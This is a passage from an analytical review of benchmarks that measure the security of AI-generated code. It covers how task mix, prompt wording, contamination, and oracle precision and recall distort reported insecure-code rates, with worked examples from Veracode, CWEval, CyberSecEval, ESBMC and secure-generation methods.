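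The same objection applies to half of the weaknesses that Veracode kept. A safe database query is right wherever the data comes from, but whether a function should clean text before displaying or logging it depends on the text's source, which Veracode concedes models cannot determine from a single function. A low score on those tasks is therefore partly due to missing information. The tasks still have some value because real assistants often lack the same information, but they are a weaker measure of a model's security knowledge than the SQL tasks.

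Because the results are so uneven, the overall score depends largely on the mix of tasks. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (July 2026) gives the average pass rate for each weakness. The table combines those rates using three hypothetical mixes of tasks.

| | SQL injection | Cryptography | Cross-site scripting | Log injection | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, July 2026 | 83% | 87% | 15% | 12% | |
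| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 49% |
| Mostly databases and encryption | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 71% |
| Mostly web pages and logging | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 28% |

The second mixture gives 0.4 × 83 + 0.4 × 87 + 0.1 × 15 + 0.1 × 12 = 70.7. The models and their answers are the same in all three rows, yet two teams would reach opposite conclusions about whether most of the code is secure.

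Changing the mix of tasks can also reverse a ranking. If one model passes 90% of the SQL and cryptography tasks and 10% of the others, while a second passes 60% and 50%, the second scores higher with equal shares, 55% to 50%. For the team that works mostly with databases and encryption, the first scores higher, 74% to 58%. A company could sensibly base its weights on records of what its developers ask for, perhaps adjusted for severity. Reweighting can't account for weaknesses outside the four, because the benchmark doesn't test them.

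Veracode's headline pass rate in July was 56%. Each weakness has the same number of tasks, so this should match the equal-share average, which is 49%. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the press release for the report, also gives averages of 51% for models specialised in coding and 52% for general-purpose ones. If every model belongs to one of those groups, the overall average must lie between 51% and 52%. The headline more likely covers the 11 newly tested models and the breakdowns a larger set, although the release describes the 56% as an average over more than 100 models tracked since the programme began.

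### The rise from 56% to 62%

Veracode's average hardly changed for a year. It was 55% in July 2025, about the same in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), and 56% in July 2026. In October 2026, Veracode (2026) reported a rise to 62%, which it attributed mainly to cross-site scripting.

The published rates for each weakness do not account for the six-point rise. Cross-site scripting rose from 15% to 18%, SQL injection from 83% to 84% and log injection from 12% to 13%, while cryptography stayed at 87%. No category rose by more than three points, so the overall rate could not have risen by six under any fixed set of weights. With equal weights, it would have risen by about one point.

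The 62% is the plain average of the 18 models in the October ranking. The rates by weakness average only 50.5%, so they probably include many older models, which would hide most of the change in newer ones. The two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, passed 73%. If each weakness still supplies a quarter of the tasks, a model that got every SQL and cryptography task right would also need to pass 46% of the rest to reach 73%. The best models must therefore do far better than the published averages on cross-site scripting (18%), log injection (13%) or both.

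The improvement on these tasks looks real. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50% in October 2025, and its Sonnet 5.5 scored 72% a year later. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 51% and its 3.8 Flash 62%. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Max scored 50% in both July and October 2026, which is some evidence that the test did not get easier. But the average rose partly because Veracode tested a different list of models. The company's claim of a record is weaker. It says that 73% beats a previous high of 68%, but it reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in its October 2025 update. In a set of 80 tasks, one task is worth 1.25 points, which is more than the gap between 72% and 73%.

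It is less clear what the newer models have learned. In 2025, Veracode attributed the poor results on cross-site scripting to missing context and thought it unlikely that language models would ever do the required analysis directly. In October 2026, it called cross-site scripting the easiest of these flaws to fix through pattern recognition. If the tasks still consist of isolated functions, the better models have presumably begun to neutralise text by default, without knowing whether it is dangerous. This is a good habit for most web pages, but if another part of the program has already neutralised the text, it will appear on the page with stray codes in it. Veracode's tests would not detect this error, because they check only that the code compiles and is secure. The company did inspect a small sample by hand in 2025, and found it extremely rare for code to be secure only because it failed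 to do its job.

Veracode also has a commercial interest in the results. It uses its own scanner as the oracle, chose weaknesses that the scanner handles well, and argues in the October announcement that a mid-priced model combined with its scanning is better value than an expensive model alone. A scanning company has little reason to invent an improvement in AI-generated code, but Veracode's interest is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

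Secure Code Warrior and Veracode rank Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna in opposite orders. Secure Code Warrior, which sells training and security rules for developers, had more than 30 models build whole applications. Without security rules, Opus had a mean risk score of 43.6 and the much cheaper Luna 19.4, where lower is better. Veracode gave Opus 73% and Luna 66%, where higher is better. The tasks differ so much that each ranking may be correct for its own benchmark, but a buyer who consulted only one would not learn that the order depends on the tasks.

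### How the request is worded

Veracode's prompts never mention security. The company reasons that there are far too many possible phrasings to test, and that programmers think about function and don't always notice when a request has security implications. The benchmark therefore measures the models' default behaviour, as CWEval does.

*Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around three ways real requests can be careless. Some prompts have ambiguous requirements, such as a request for a login service that doesn't say how to protect passwords. Others leave out the setting, such as whether a file-upload service will be open to the public. In the rest, the developer asks for something that conflicts with good practice, such as turning off the check on a server's identity for convenience. The 2,700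 test cases form 1,350 pairs, with 50 pairs for each kind of request in each of nine languages. One prompt in each pair carries the risk, and the other makes the same request with security guidance added.

Ma and colleagues collected five answers to each prompt from eight models. Static analysers and human experts, with help from GPT-5, then checked the answers for vulnerabilities. For every model, more than 56% of the answers to the risky prompts were vulnerable. Prompts with ambiguous requirements led to vulnerable answers most often (66%), and prompts that conflicted with good practice did so least often (52%), perhaps because models respond more cautiously to openly risky requests. The added guidance reduced each model's rate by between 37% and 45%.

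Some of the prompts come from GitHub issues, Stack Overflow questions, and internal developer logs, which makes them more realistic than summaries of insecure code. But Ma and colleagues added hand-designed prompts to fill gaps, and they gave each scenario and language the same number. Even if the individual prompts resemble real ones, the mix doesn't match real use, so neither the 56% nor Veracode's average estimates everyday risk.

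In the example pair that Ma and colleagues print, even the risky prompt asks the model to make the code secure, and the improved version adds a list of specific dangers to avoid, so this pair compares a vague reminder with a detailed one. Secure Code Warrior similarly reports that vague instructions achieved little, while curated rules cut its risk measure by up to 70%. The company sells such rules, so it has a financial interest in this result, but the result is consistent with that of Ma and colleagues.

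Ma and colleagues warn that guidance can backfire. In the conflict scenario, up to 19% of the pairs went from a secure answer to a vulnerable one, and the net gain shrank to 12 percentage points. Chance alone could produce a figure like 19%, because the models answered the two prompts independently. If guidance lowered the vulnerable share from 52% to 40%, random pairing would match a secure first answer with a vulnerable second one in 0.48 × 0.40 = 19% of cases, even if the guidance made no answer worse. The net gain is therefore more informative, and it is small in this scenario.

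Security guidance can also affect comparisons between models. In Secure Code Warrior's tests, security rules cut risk by an average of 54% for the safer half of the models and 34% for the riskier half. The gap between two models tested with plain requests may therefore be a poor estimate of the gap at a company that attaches rules to every request.

### Scoring a prompt with its likely variants

One way to handle wording is to stop treating a single prompt as the item and score a whole family of phrasings. Vallez and colleagues do this with *Prompt Exposure*, the measure behind the severity-weighted ranking in which CodeLlama 70B moved from last place to first. For each task they had ChatGPT write ten rewordings, then drew 25 programs from the model for each of the 11 versions. The score is

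PE = log<sub>2</sub> (average over the wordings of 2<sup>*S*</sup> × *P* × *R*)

where *S* is the typical severity of the weakness on the 0-to-10 scale, *P* is the share of valid programs that contain it, and *R* is the likelihood that someone would phrase the request that way. Negative results count as zero.

Suppose the severity is 8 and, for simplicity, *R* is 1 for every wording. If all 11 wordings always produce the flaw, the exposure is 8. If they all produce it half the time, the exposure is 7, because halving the chance takes off one point. If one wording always produces the flaw and the other ten never do, the exposure is about 4.5. In that last case, a benchmark that tested only one wording would give a failure rate of 100% if it used the wording that produces the flaw and 0% if it used any other.

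The results for individual tasks are more useful than the totals. On one file-path task, all seven models scored 6.9 or 7.0, so rewording the request hardly helped. On the three SQL injection tasks, no model scored above 1.6, which agrees with Veracode's finding that models mostly handle SQL injection well. On a task involving operating-system commands, scores ranged from 0.0 for CodeGemma 7B to 7.5 for Qwen3 Coder. A company that needs such commands would learn more from those scores than from any overall ranking.

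The overall score for a model averages the tasks on the same doubling scale, so the worst tasks dominate. For CodeLlama 70B, the single file-path task contributes about half of the total before the final logarithm. This weighting is defensible if the severities are right, but it makes the ranking depend heavily on which few severe tasks are in the set.

The weakest component is *R*, which Vallez and colleagues derive from how predictable the wording is to a reference language model. This is a proxy for what developers type, and records of real requests would be better. The tasks come from *Asleep at the Keyboard* and had been public for about four years by the time of this study. Vallez and colleagues had to correct errors in four of the 17, such as references to missing imports, before using them.

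### Contamination and training to the test

The common ways of writing test items make contamination likely. CyberSecEval's items come from open-source code, which model developers collect in bulk, and Bhatt and colleagues list contamination among the benchmark's limitations. Peng and colleagues designed CWEval's tasks with the help of published documentation on CWE weaknesses, which anyone who trains a model on the public web will probably include. They say earlier benchmarks also used this documentation. One of those benchmarks is SecurityEval, a set of Python tasks from 2022.

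Contamination usually raises a benchmark score, but in a secure-coding benchmark it can also lower it. A model that has memorized a documentation page may reproduce the page's corrected example and look safer than it is. In CyberSecEval, the memorized continuation is the insecure line, so a model that reproduces it will look worse. A tester who finds signs of contamination therefore still has to work out whether it raised or lowered the score.

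Bhatt and colleagues label each mined item with the GitHub repository it came from, so that developers can leave that code out of training. This works only if developers do so, and copies of popular code may remain in the training data even then. Outsiders can test for memorization by giving a model the opening of an item and checking whether it continues with details that nobody could guess, such as an odd variable name or the exact text of a comment. They can also rename everything in an item, keep the security decision the same, and compare the results with those for the original. A large difference suggests memorization, but Pearce and colleagues saw results change after edits as small as a misspelling, so the comparison needs many rewritten versions of many items.

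The most direct remedy is to write new tasks after a model's training data ends and compare its results with those on older tasks of similar difficulty. Automation makes this cheap, at about five US cents for each task that passed RiskyPy's checks. However, a newly worded task may still repeat an old problem, because the language model that writes the tasks learned from the same public code.

A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark without training it on the test items, by concentrating on the same weaknesses or on whatever passes the analyser. Bhatt and colleagues want developers to refine their models against CyberSecEval, and Vallez and colleagues say Meta used it to improve the 70-billion-parameter Code Llama. This is a reasonable use of a benchmark, but a better score afterwards doesn't show how far the improvement extends beyond what the benchmark tests.

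To find out, evaluators can look for improvement on something the training did not target. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues made a small check of this kind when they had two models repair any code that Bandit had flagged. The share of answers with no Bandit findings rose from 10% to 53% for one model and from 5% to 59% for the other, as expected when Bandit guided the repairs. The share with no findings from Semgrep, the second analyser, also rose, from 33% to 79% and from 35% to 83%, even though Semgrep was not used in the repairs. The models had therefore done more than satisfy one tool's rules, but the repairs also roughly halved the share of programs that worked.

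Researchers could test Veracode's October result in a similar way by giving the same 18 models tasks on weaknesses outside the four and checking the answers with a different analyser or a set of real attacks. If the models that gained most on Veracode's tasks also did best on the new ones, it would be hard to attribute the rise to a few coding patterns that suit the company's scanner.

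## Detecting vulnerabilities in the generated code

An insecure-code rate is the share of programs that an oracle flags, and the oracle can miss insecure programs or flag secure ones. If it misses half of the insecure programs and raises few false alarms, the measured rate will be about half the true rate. If it misses more of one model's flaws than another's, the benchmark can also rank the two models in the wrong order.

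### One function and several oracles

The table shows how oracles' verdicts can differ, using five ways to write the unsubscribe function that Pearce and colleagues gave to Copilot and three simplified, invented oracles. The pattern rule flags any database call that joins pieces of text. The data-flow rule flags a program if text from a visitor can end up inside a query. The attack test submits `x' OR '1'='1` and checks whether other people's subscriptions are still there.

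| How the function works | Secure? | Pattern rule | Data-flow rule | Attack test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the address into the query inside the database call | No | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Joins the address into the query one line before the call | No | Misses | Flags | Flags |
| Deletes "OR" from the address, then joins it inside the call | No | Flags | Flags | Misses |
| Accepts only letters, digits, dots, hyphens and @, then joins the address inside the call | Yes | Wrongly flags | Wrongly flags | Passes |
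| Sends the address separately, but joins a fixed table name into the query | Yes | Wrongly flags | Passes | Passes |

Pattern rules depend on the form of the code. The detector in CyberSecEval has 189 of them, some written as regular expressions and the rest in two languages made for describing code patterns. These rules are fast, but a programmer can accidentally evade them by joining strings one line earlier.

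Data-flow analysis, which CodeQL offers, traces a value from where it enters the program to where it could do harm. The analysis depends on identifying where untrusted data enters and which operations make it safe. If a model has written only a single function, the code may not show that an input comes from a user, and the tool then won't report the vulnerability. The tool may also raise a false alarm about a function that checks its input properly, if that check isn't among the operations the tool treats as safe.

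Whether that alarm is a mistake depends on what "insecure" means. No attack works on the version that accepts only harmless characters. But joining text into a query is poor practice, because somebody may later loosen the check to admit an address such as `o'brien@example.com`. Bhatt and colleagues built CyberSecEval's detector to find insecure practices, so by their definition it would be right to flag this version, even though an oracle based on attacks would be right to pass it.

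The attack test misses the version that deletes "OR" because the deletion happens to break the particular input the test uses. SQL treats `or` and `OR` alike, so an attacker who typed it in lower case would delete every subscription. Attack tests raise fewer false alarms because they check for actual damage, but some rely on an indirect sign of it. For example, CWEval uses a time limit to detect certain denial-of-service flaws, so a safe but slow program would fail.

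A language model acting as judge would probably get all five versions right, because SQL injection is so widely documented. It can also assess flaws that no input reveals, such as an outdated encryption algorithm. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 98 scenarios drawn from vulnerabilities in Alibaba's own code. The benchmark uses attack tests wherever an attack can trigger the flaw. For weak cryptography, hard-coded passwords and information leaks, it takes a majority vote among an odd number of language models. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, the vote is right about 90% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. Judges may well share mistakes. Hermann and colleagues cite research in which language models appeared to detect vulnerabilities even though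 the code did not contain enough information to tell.

*Formal verification* mathematically proves whether a program can break a stated rule. The verifier that researchers have run on generated C code checks rules about memory and arithmetic. It does not model how a database interprets a query, so a C version of any of the five functions could pass its checks.

Manual review is usually the standard for judging the other oracles, but it is slow and requires judgement. *SecurityEval Dataset* (Siddiq and Santos, 2022) includes a task in which the model has to open a database connection. Its example of an insecure answer contains the username `user` and the password `password`. One reviewer might call this a hard-coded password, and another a placeholder that the developer will replace.

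### Accuracy against hand labels

*Precision* is the share of flagged programs that are truly insecure, and *recall* is the share of truly insecure programs that the detector flags. To estimate both, Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 model-written answers by hand in each of eight languages. Their detector had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79% on these answers, which they considered good enough for measuring a model's overall tendency. Its recall was far lower on the benchmark's own mined excerpts, where Peng and colleagues found that it flagged only 29%, so recall depends on the kind of code as well as on the detector.

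Results for CodeQL differ even more. Siddiq and Santos gave Copilot 130 Python prompts covering 75 types of weakness and checked each answer for the weakness its prompt targeted. They found it by hand in 96 answers (73.84%). CodeQL found it in 24 (18.46%), and a second analyser, Bandit, found it in 14. Even if all 24 of CodeQL's alarms were correct, its recall was only 25%.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, report a far better result. They inspected 40 model-written programs, half of which CodeQL had flagged, and agreed with it on 37. Its one false alarm warned of an overflow that could not happen, because the program was writing a number between 0 and 1, to two decimal places, into a space for 100 characters. One of its two misses was a program that requested memory and used it without checking that the request had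 succeeded. These counts give CodeQL a precision of 95% and a recall of 90.5%.

The choice of rules is probably part of the explanation. Sun and colleagues tested for 26 types of weakness using 41 CodeQL rules, 12 of them written for specific test scenarios. SecurityEval covers nearly three times as many types, and CodeQL presumably has no suitable rule for many of them. Hermann and colleagues found that most of the 246 analysers they surveyed concentrate on a few familiar weaknesses, such as injection and memory errors.

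The 90.5% recall is also too high for an ordinary batch of programs, because CodeQL had flagged half of the sample. If it flagged 30% of a model's programs, and still 5% of the flagged programs were secure and 10% of the unflagged ones were insecure, then out of 1,000 programs it would catch 285 insecure ones and miss 70, a recall of 80%. The sample is also small. Finding two insecure programs among 20 unflagged ones is consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 1% to 32%, which would put the recall in this example between 56% and 97%.

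Scanners do much worse on whole applications. In *RealVuln*, Pellew and Raza (2026) tested 15 scanners on 26 deliberately insecure Python applications, mostly made for teaching. They labelled by hand 676 vulnerabilities and 120 pieces of safe code that look dangerous. In one safe example, a login function passes the visitor's text to a library that automatically keeps data separate from instructions. The table shows some of their results alongside the other measurements.

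| Oracle | Code | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval's detector | 400 model-written answers | 96% | 79% |
| CodeQL, 41 chosen rules | 40 model-written programs, half of them flagged | 95% | 90.5% |
| CodeQL on SecurityEval | 130 Copilot answers | not reported | at most 25% |
| Semgrep | 26 insecure applications | 20.5% | 17.5% |
| Snyk Code | 26 insecure applications | 28.2% | 16.7% |
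| SonarQube | 26 insecure applications | 61.1% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a scanner | 26 insecure applications | 78.5% | 49.8% |

Semgrep found about 118 of the 676 vulnerabilities (17.5% recall) and raised about 580 alarms to do so (20.5% precision). About four in five of its alarms were false, and it missed more than four in five of the vulnerabilities. Comparing only the total number of alarms with the total number of vulnerabilities would make the tool look nearly accurate.

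The language models' advantage was greatest for flaws that are found by following what the code does. They found 95% of the SQL injections, compared with 32% for the rule-based tools, and 83% of the command injections, compared with 24%. These results give some support for using the models as judges, but the applications are public, so the models may have learned their flaws in training. The traps reduce that problem to some extent, since remembering that a file is insecure doesn't help a model recognise the safe code in it.

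These figures don't transfer directly to generated code. People wrote the applications, every scanner ran with its default settings, and a scanner had to report the right file, type of weakness and approximate line to get credit. Any alarm without a match counted as false, even if it pointed to a real but unlabelled flaw. Pellew and Raza's company sells one of the scanners. That scanner comes first on their preferred measure, which gives recall nine times the weight of precision. With equal weights, Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes first. An oracle that misses many flaws can still compare models fairly if it misses the same share of each model's flaws, so neither weighting quite suits a benchmark.

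### Correcting a flagged rate

When someone has measured an oracle's precision and recall, a reader can use them to estimate the true insecure-code rate. CyberSecEval's detector flagged about 30% of the answers in the original study. Out of 1,000 answers, that makes 300 alarms, of which 96%, or 288, are correct. Those 288 are 79% of all the insecure answers, so the total is 288 / 0.79, or about 365. In general,

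true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

and here 0.30 × 0.96 / 0.79 = 0.36. The detector raised 12 false alarms and missed about 77 insecure answers, so the published rate was too low by about six percentage points.

The corrected rate is uncertain too. If 36% of the 400 hand-labelled answers were insecure, the recall estimate is based on only about 145 programs, and its 95% interval is roughly 72% to 86%. The true rate could then be between 33% and 40%, before counting any other source of error.

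This kind of correction doesn't change the ranking if the detector's precision and recall are the same for every model. But suppose a second model has a flagged rate of 28%, compared with 30% for the first, and the detector catches only 60% of the second model's flaws, with the same precision. The second model's true rate is then 0.28 × 0.96 / 0.60, or about 45%, which is about eight points higher than the first model's. The second model would rank behind the first if the detector's recall on its code were anywhere below about 74%.

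Recall is likely to vary between models. One model may join text inside the database call, where a pattern rule catches it, while another builds the query in a separate function, where the rule may miss it. Models may also differ in which weaknesses they produce, and a detector is usually better at finding some weaknesses than others. Recall also falls when developers train a model against the detector, because the flaws that remain are mostly ones it misses. Researchers usually use static analysers to test methods that add security advice to the prompt, and *SoK* warns that the reported gains may reflect the analyser more than the code.

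Precision can change even if the detector behaves in exactly the same way. In the example, the detector wrongly flagged 12 of the 635 secure answers, or 1.9%. A much safer model writes more secure answers and so gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. For such a model, it is better to assume that the false-alarm rate stays constant and use

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

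With a flagged rate of 10%, this gives 10.5%, while the simpler formula gives 12.2%. The results differ because the precision is now only about 83%. As models improve, a precision measured on older, less secure models becomes less suitable.

### A hand-labelled sample for each model

Testers can label a sample of every model's programs instead of assuming that error rates carry over. Reviewers would label some flagged and some unflagged programs without knowing which model wrote each one or what the detector reported. The true rate of insecure programs is then the flagged share times the proportion of those that are insecure, plus the unflagged share times the proportion of those that are insecure.

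Suppose testers label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged programs from each model in the example. For the first model, 96 of the flagged programs and 11 of the unflagged ones are insecure, so the estimated true rate is 0.30 × 0.96 + 0.70 × 0.11, or about 36%. For the second, the counts are 96 and 25, which gives 0.28 × 0.96 + 0.72 × 0.25, or about 45%. The second model therefore has the higher estimated rate of insecure code, even though a smaller share of its programs was flagged. But even with 400 labels in all, the difference of about eight points is only about twice its standard error of nearly four points.

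Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the unflagged programs, so labeling more of them helps most. Testers who review only the flagged programs can estimate precision but not recall. Testers should also have two people label some of the same programs, since a disagreement about placeholder passwords could easily shift the result by a few points.

SecurityEval shows what happens without such a sample. Siddiq and Santos suggest that automated checks may miss insecure code but still help with a quick comparison of two tools. In their test, Copilot looked worse than a second model, InCoder, by every method. CodeQL flagged 24 of Copilot's answers and 20 of InCoder's, while the manual counts were 96 and 88. But CodeQL caught at most 25% of Copilot's flaws and 23% of InCoder's, so its error rate happened to be similar for both models. Differences of four and eight answers out of 130 are also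 too small to show which model is safer.

### CWEval's tests and reference answers

CWEval avoids static analysis, and Peng and colleagues use one CodeQL rule to show why. In their example, a program must redirect users to a URL they supply, but only if it belongs to an approved site. The rule looks for three common but unsafe ways of checking the URL, such as testing whether the approved site's name appears anywhere in it. The rule caught two flawed programs, missed two others that did the check slightly differently, and flagged a safe one.

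CWEval runs the program instead, on tasks that cover 31 types of weakness in five languages. Its security tests check for the damage an attack would do, which doesn't always show in the program's output. To detect SQL injection, the tests can check whether the program has altered data it should have left alone. To detect memory errors in C, CWEval builds the program with a tool that reports any access outside the permitted memory.

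Peng and colleagues tried their detailed task descriptions on common language models and rewrote the unclear descriptions, so that a failure is unlikely to come from misunderstanding the task. They first wrote each task in one programming language, then had a language model translate it into others and corrected the translations by hand.

Each task has a secure and an insecure reference answer, which are used to check the tests themselves. Both must pass the functional tests, but the secure answer must also pass every security test, and the insecure one must fail at least one. Running the insecure answer shows whether the attacks are strong enough to expose a known flaw, and running the secure one shows whether the tests are so strict that they reject good code. A model's answer counts as a full success only if it passes both the functional and the security tests.

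The reference answers show that the tests work on two programs, but models write thousands of others. A flaw that differs from the one in the insecure answer may need a different attack to expose it. Suppose the approved site is `example.com` and the security test tries the address `https://attacker.net/example.com`. A program that checks only whether the site's name ends in `example.com` will correctly reject this address and pass the test. However, it will also accept `https://badexample.com`, which anyone could register and the test doesn't try.

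A passed attack test therefore shows that a program resisted the inputs the testers tried. Chen and colleagues make the same point about SecCodeBench-V2, for which they try several attacks per scenario when they can and have security experts review every test twice. Adding an attack can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse. If the tests raise no false alarms, the share of programs that pass is an upper limit on the share that are secure, and it partly depends on how inventive the testers were.

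Attack tests, like static analysers, can favour one model over another. If one model tends to make the same mistake as the insecure reference answer and another makes a less familiar one, the tests will catch more of the first model's flaws. A hand-labelled sample of the programs, particularly those that passed, is just as useful here.

### Formal verification of 331,000 C programs

A verifier can cover every possible input, which no set of attack tests can do. *How secure is AI-generated Code* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2024) applied a verifier called ESBMC to 331,000 C programs generated by nine language models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini Pro 1.0. ESBMC found at least one error in 62.07% of the programs.

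ESBMC treats a program as a sequence of states, each consisting of a position in the code and the values of all the variables. It then builds a logical formula, which in simplified form is

start(*s*<sub>0</sub>) and step(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>) and … and step(*s*<sub>*k*−1</sub>, *s*<sub>*k*</sub>) and (some *s*<sub>*i*</sub> breaks a rule)

The first part of the formula describes how the program may begin, and the middle parts describe what each line does. The last part requires that the program break at least one of the rules within *k* steps. A tool called a solver searches for values that make the whole formula true. If it finds some, they describe a *counterexample*, a specific run that leads to the error. If none exist, the program can't break any of the rules within *k* steps.

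Tihanyi and colleagues illustrate this with a program that GPT-4 wrote to add two numbers. A 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If the user enters that number and 1, the total wraps around to −2,147,483,648. ESBMC reports this as an arithmetic overflow, along with a buffer overflow at each of the two points where the program reads a number. When the researchers asked for a secure version, GPT-4 added a check that the input was a number, but all three errors remained.

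The limit of *k* steps matters for programs with loops, because a search that stops after a hundred passes will miss an error that first appears on the thousandth. In an earlier study of 112,000 programs by GPT-3.5-turbo, the team used a limited search and found errors in 51.24%. They removed the limit for the larger study, though each program still had a time limit. Programs that ran out of time without a counterexample did not count as vulnerable, so the 62% is a minimum. Because both the models and the search had changed, the rise from 51% doesn't show that newer models write worse code.

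The 62% is also not comparable with CyberSecEval's 30% or the 40% from *Asleep at the Keyboard*. Tihanyi and colleagues used neutral prompts for varied small programs, while the other two benchmarks used tasks where a known security mistake was likely. From this difference alone, one might expect the neutral prompts to produce a lower rate.

The rate is higher because ESBMC counts any overflow that some input can cause as an error, whether or not anyone could gain from it. The person most likely to enter 2,147,483,647 into the adding program is its own user, who will see a wrong total. The two reported buffer overflows are more doubtful. The version that GPT-4 wrote when asked for secure code reads each number with a command that stores a single integer of fixed size. A number that is too large can give an unpredictable value, but it doesn't overwrite neighbouring memory. Tihanyi and colleagues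 acknowledge that ESBMC detects software safety problems as well as flaws that attackers could exploit.

The 62% figure also covers many kinds of error in programs that average 86 lines, whereas Pearce and colleagues checked each short program for one targeted weakness. A program with more risky points is more likely to be flawed, even if the model's error rate at each point is the same. If a model makes a mistake at 20% of risky points, a program with one such point has a 20% chance of being flawed, and a program with five has a 67% chance.

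ESBMC can't detect most of what the web-focused benchmarks measure, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting and weak cryptography. The errors it does detect match only six entries in MITRE's 2023 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. It checks for errors like the missing memory check that CodeQL overlooked in Sun and colleagues' sample, but it would miss an SQL injection that CodeQL catches. The same set of programs could therefore have a high vulnerability rate under either tool and a low one under the other.

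The study is less informative about which model is safest. Tihanyi and colleagues describe the differences between models as minor, but *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work with the verifier, reports that the rates in this line of research vary substantially with the model and the prompt. It also describes the errors as similar in kind to those in human-written code. That is plausible for overflows and misused pointers, but it doesn't establish that people make them as often.

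The models' rates are hard to compare because some programs are simpler than others. A program that only prints "hello world", for example, has no errors for ESBMC to find. Tihanyi and colleagues therefore also recorded each program's length and complexity, and they warn that a model with fewer errors may just be writing shorter, simpler code.

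## Scoring security together with working code

If a model returns a function that does nothing, the function has no vulnerability, so it passes both a static analyser and an attack test that checks only for damage. *SoK* notes a less obvious case, in which a program stops an attack by breaking a feature it was supposed to provide, as an upload page would if it rejected every file.

For a long time, researchers developing methods to make models write safer code usually measured security on one set of tasks and working code on another. The security tasks rarely came with functional tests, and most of the functional tasks were too simple for a security flaw to arise. A model could therefore have scored well on both sets even if it answered every security task with an empty function.

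### Removing the flaw by removing the code

Dai, Xu and Tao checked the same programs for both security and function in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2026), first circulated as *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (2025). They covered four methods of generating secure code. SVEN and SafeCoder train a model further on secure and insecure examples. CodeGuard+ steers the model towards secure code during generation and adds security hints to the prompt. PromSec scans the finished code, repairs it with a second neural network, turns the repaired code into a new prompt, and repeats this until the scanner finds no vulnerabilities.

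The tasks came from two Python collections, BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks) and SecCodePLT+ (1,201). SecCodePLT+ had no functional tests, so Dai and colleagues had a language model write test inputs and used the reference program's outputs as the correct answers. They counted a program as secure only if three scanners (CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit) all found no problems. The table shows how PromSec changed GPT-3.5's results on BigCodeBench.

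| Share of answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with PromSec |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm from CodeQL | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| No alarm from Bearer | 64.5% | 73.3% |
| No alarm from Bandit | 75.4% | 84.7% |
| Pass all functional tests | 50.8% | 31.7% |
| Pass all functional tests, with no alarm from any scanner | 32.2% | 24.5% |

PromSec made the code about nine points safer when judged by Bearer or Bandit alone, but it left about 88 fewer programs that both worked and triggered no warnings.

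To find out why, Dai and colleagues read the code from one small model, DeepSeek-Coder. PromSec had turned 63 of the model's working but flagged answers into unflagged answers that no longer worked. In 58 of the 63, the flagged code was gone. The same was true of 52 of 69 such answers for SVEN, 21 of 31 for CodeGuard+ and 12 of 20 for SafeCoder. A few of the others repeated one word over and over. In one case, the task was to create text files with a random digit in each. On its own, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a function that did this, but with CodeGuard+ it produced little more than the function's first line.

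It is debatable whether the original function was insecure. Dai and colleagues say it was, because it writes to whatever directory the caller names. But the task asked for that behaviour, which is dangerous only if a stranger can choose the directory. They also fault CodeQL for passing a function that runs a backup script supplied by the caller, although the task asked for that too. When a scanner flags the requested behaviour itself, a method can clear the alarm only by adding an unrequested restriction or leaving the task undone. Some of the deletions may therefore result from how the scanners define a flaw, though an empty function is still useless.

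Scoring security and function together doesn't correct for an inaccurate security check. Dai and colleagues write that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of vulnerabilities, but their own results suggest that it can miss far more. They labelled about 40 answers by hand, all from one combination of model and method, and CodeQL flagged only 2 of the 21 vulnerable ones. Bandit flagged 3 and Bearer 9. They also tried two language models as judges. Qwen2.5 caught 20 of the 21 vulnerable answers but also flagged 18 of the 21 secure ones. Llama 3.3 flagged every answer, so its perfect recall doesn't show that it can tell vulnerable code from secure code.

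The main result does not depend on scanners, however. Peng and colleagues tested SafeCoder with CWEval's attack tests and found that the trained model produced code that was both secure and working much less often than the original model did. The more important limitation is the age and size of the models. Most models in Dai and colleagues' study were small, the strongest was GPT-4o, and PromSec lowered GPT-4o's secure-and-working rate only from 37.7% to 35.6%. These results therefore don't establish that today's best models respond to security training by deleting code.

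*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop. The study ran SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on 180 Python tasks and counted an answer as a success only if it passed CodeQL, Bandit, a GPT-4o review and executable tests. By this standard, static analysers overstated security by a factor of 7 to 21. At a factor of 21, a method that static analysis rated 63% secure would produce secure, working code 3% of the time.

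Broken code explains only part of that factor. Tessa and colleagues found that 37% to 60% of the supposedly secure answers did not work. Removing 60% of the answers divides the rate by 2.5, so a further factor of about three or more must come from the stricter definition of security. *Position* (2026), by the same team, cites an earlier test in which SVEN's security rate fell from 71.9% to 29.1%, also a factor of 2.5, once the code had to work too. The further factor of three or more depends partly on GPT-4o's judgement. If GPT-4o raises as many false alarms as the judges in Dai and colleagues' study, it also failed some good code, and the lowest rates are too low.

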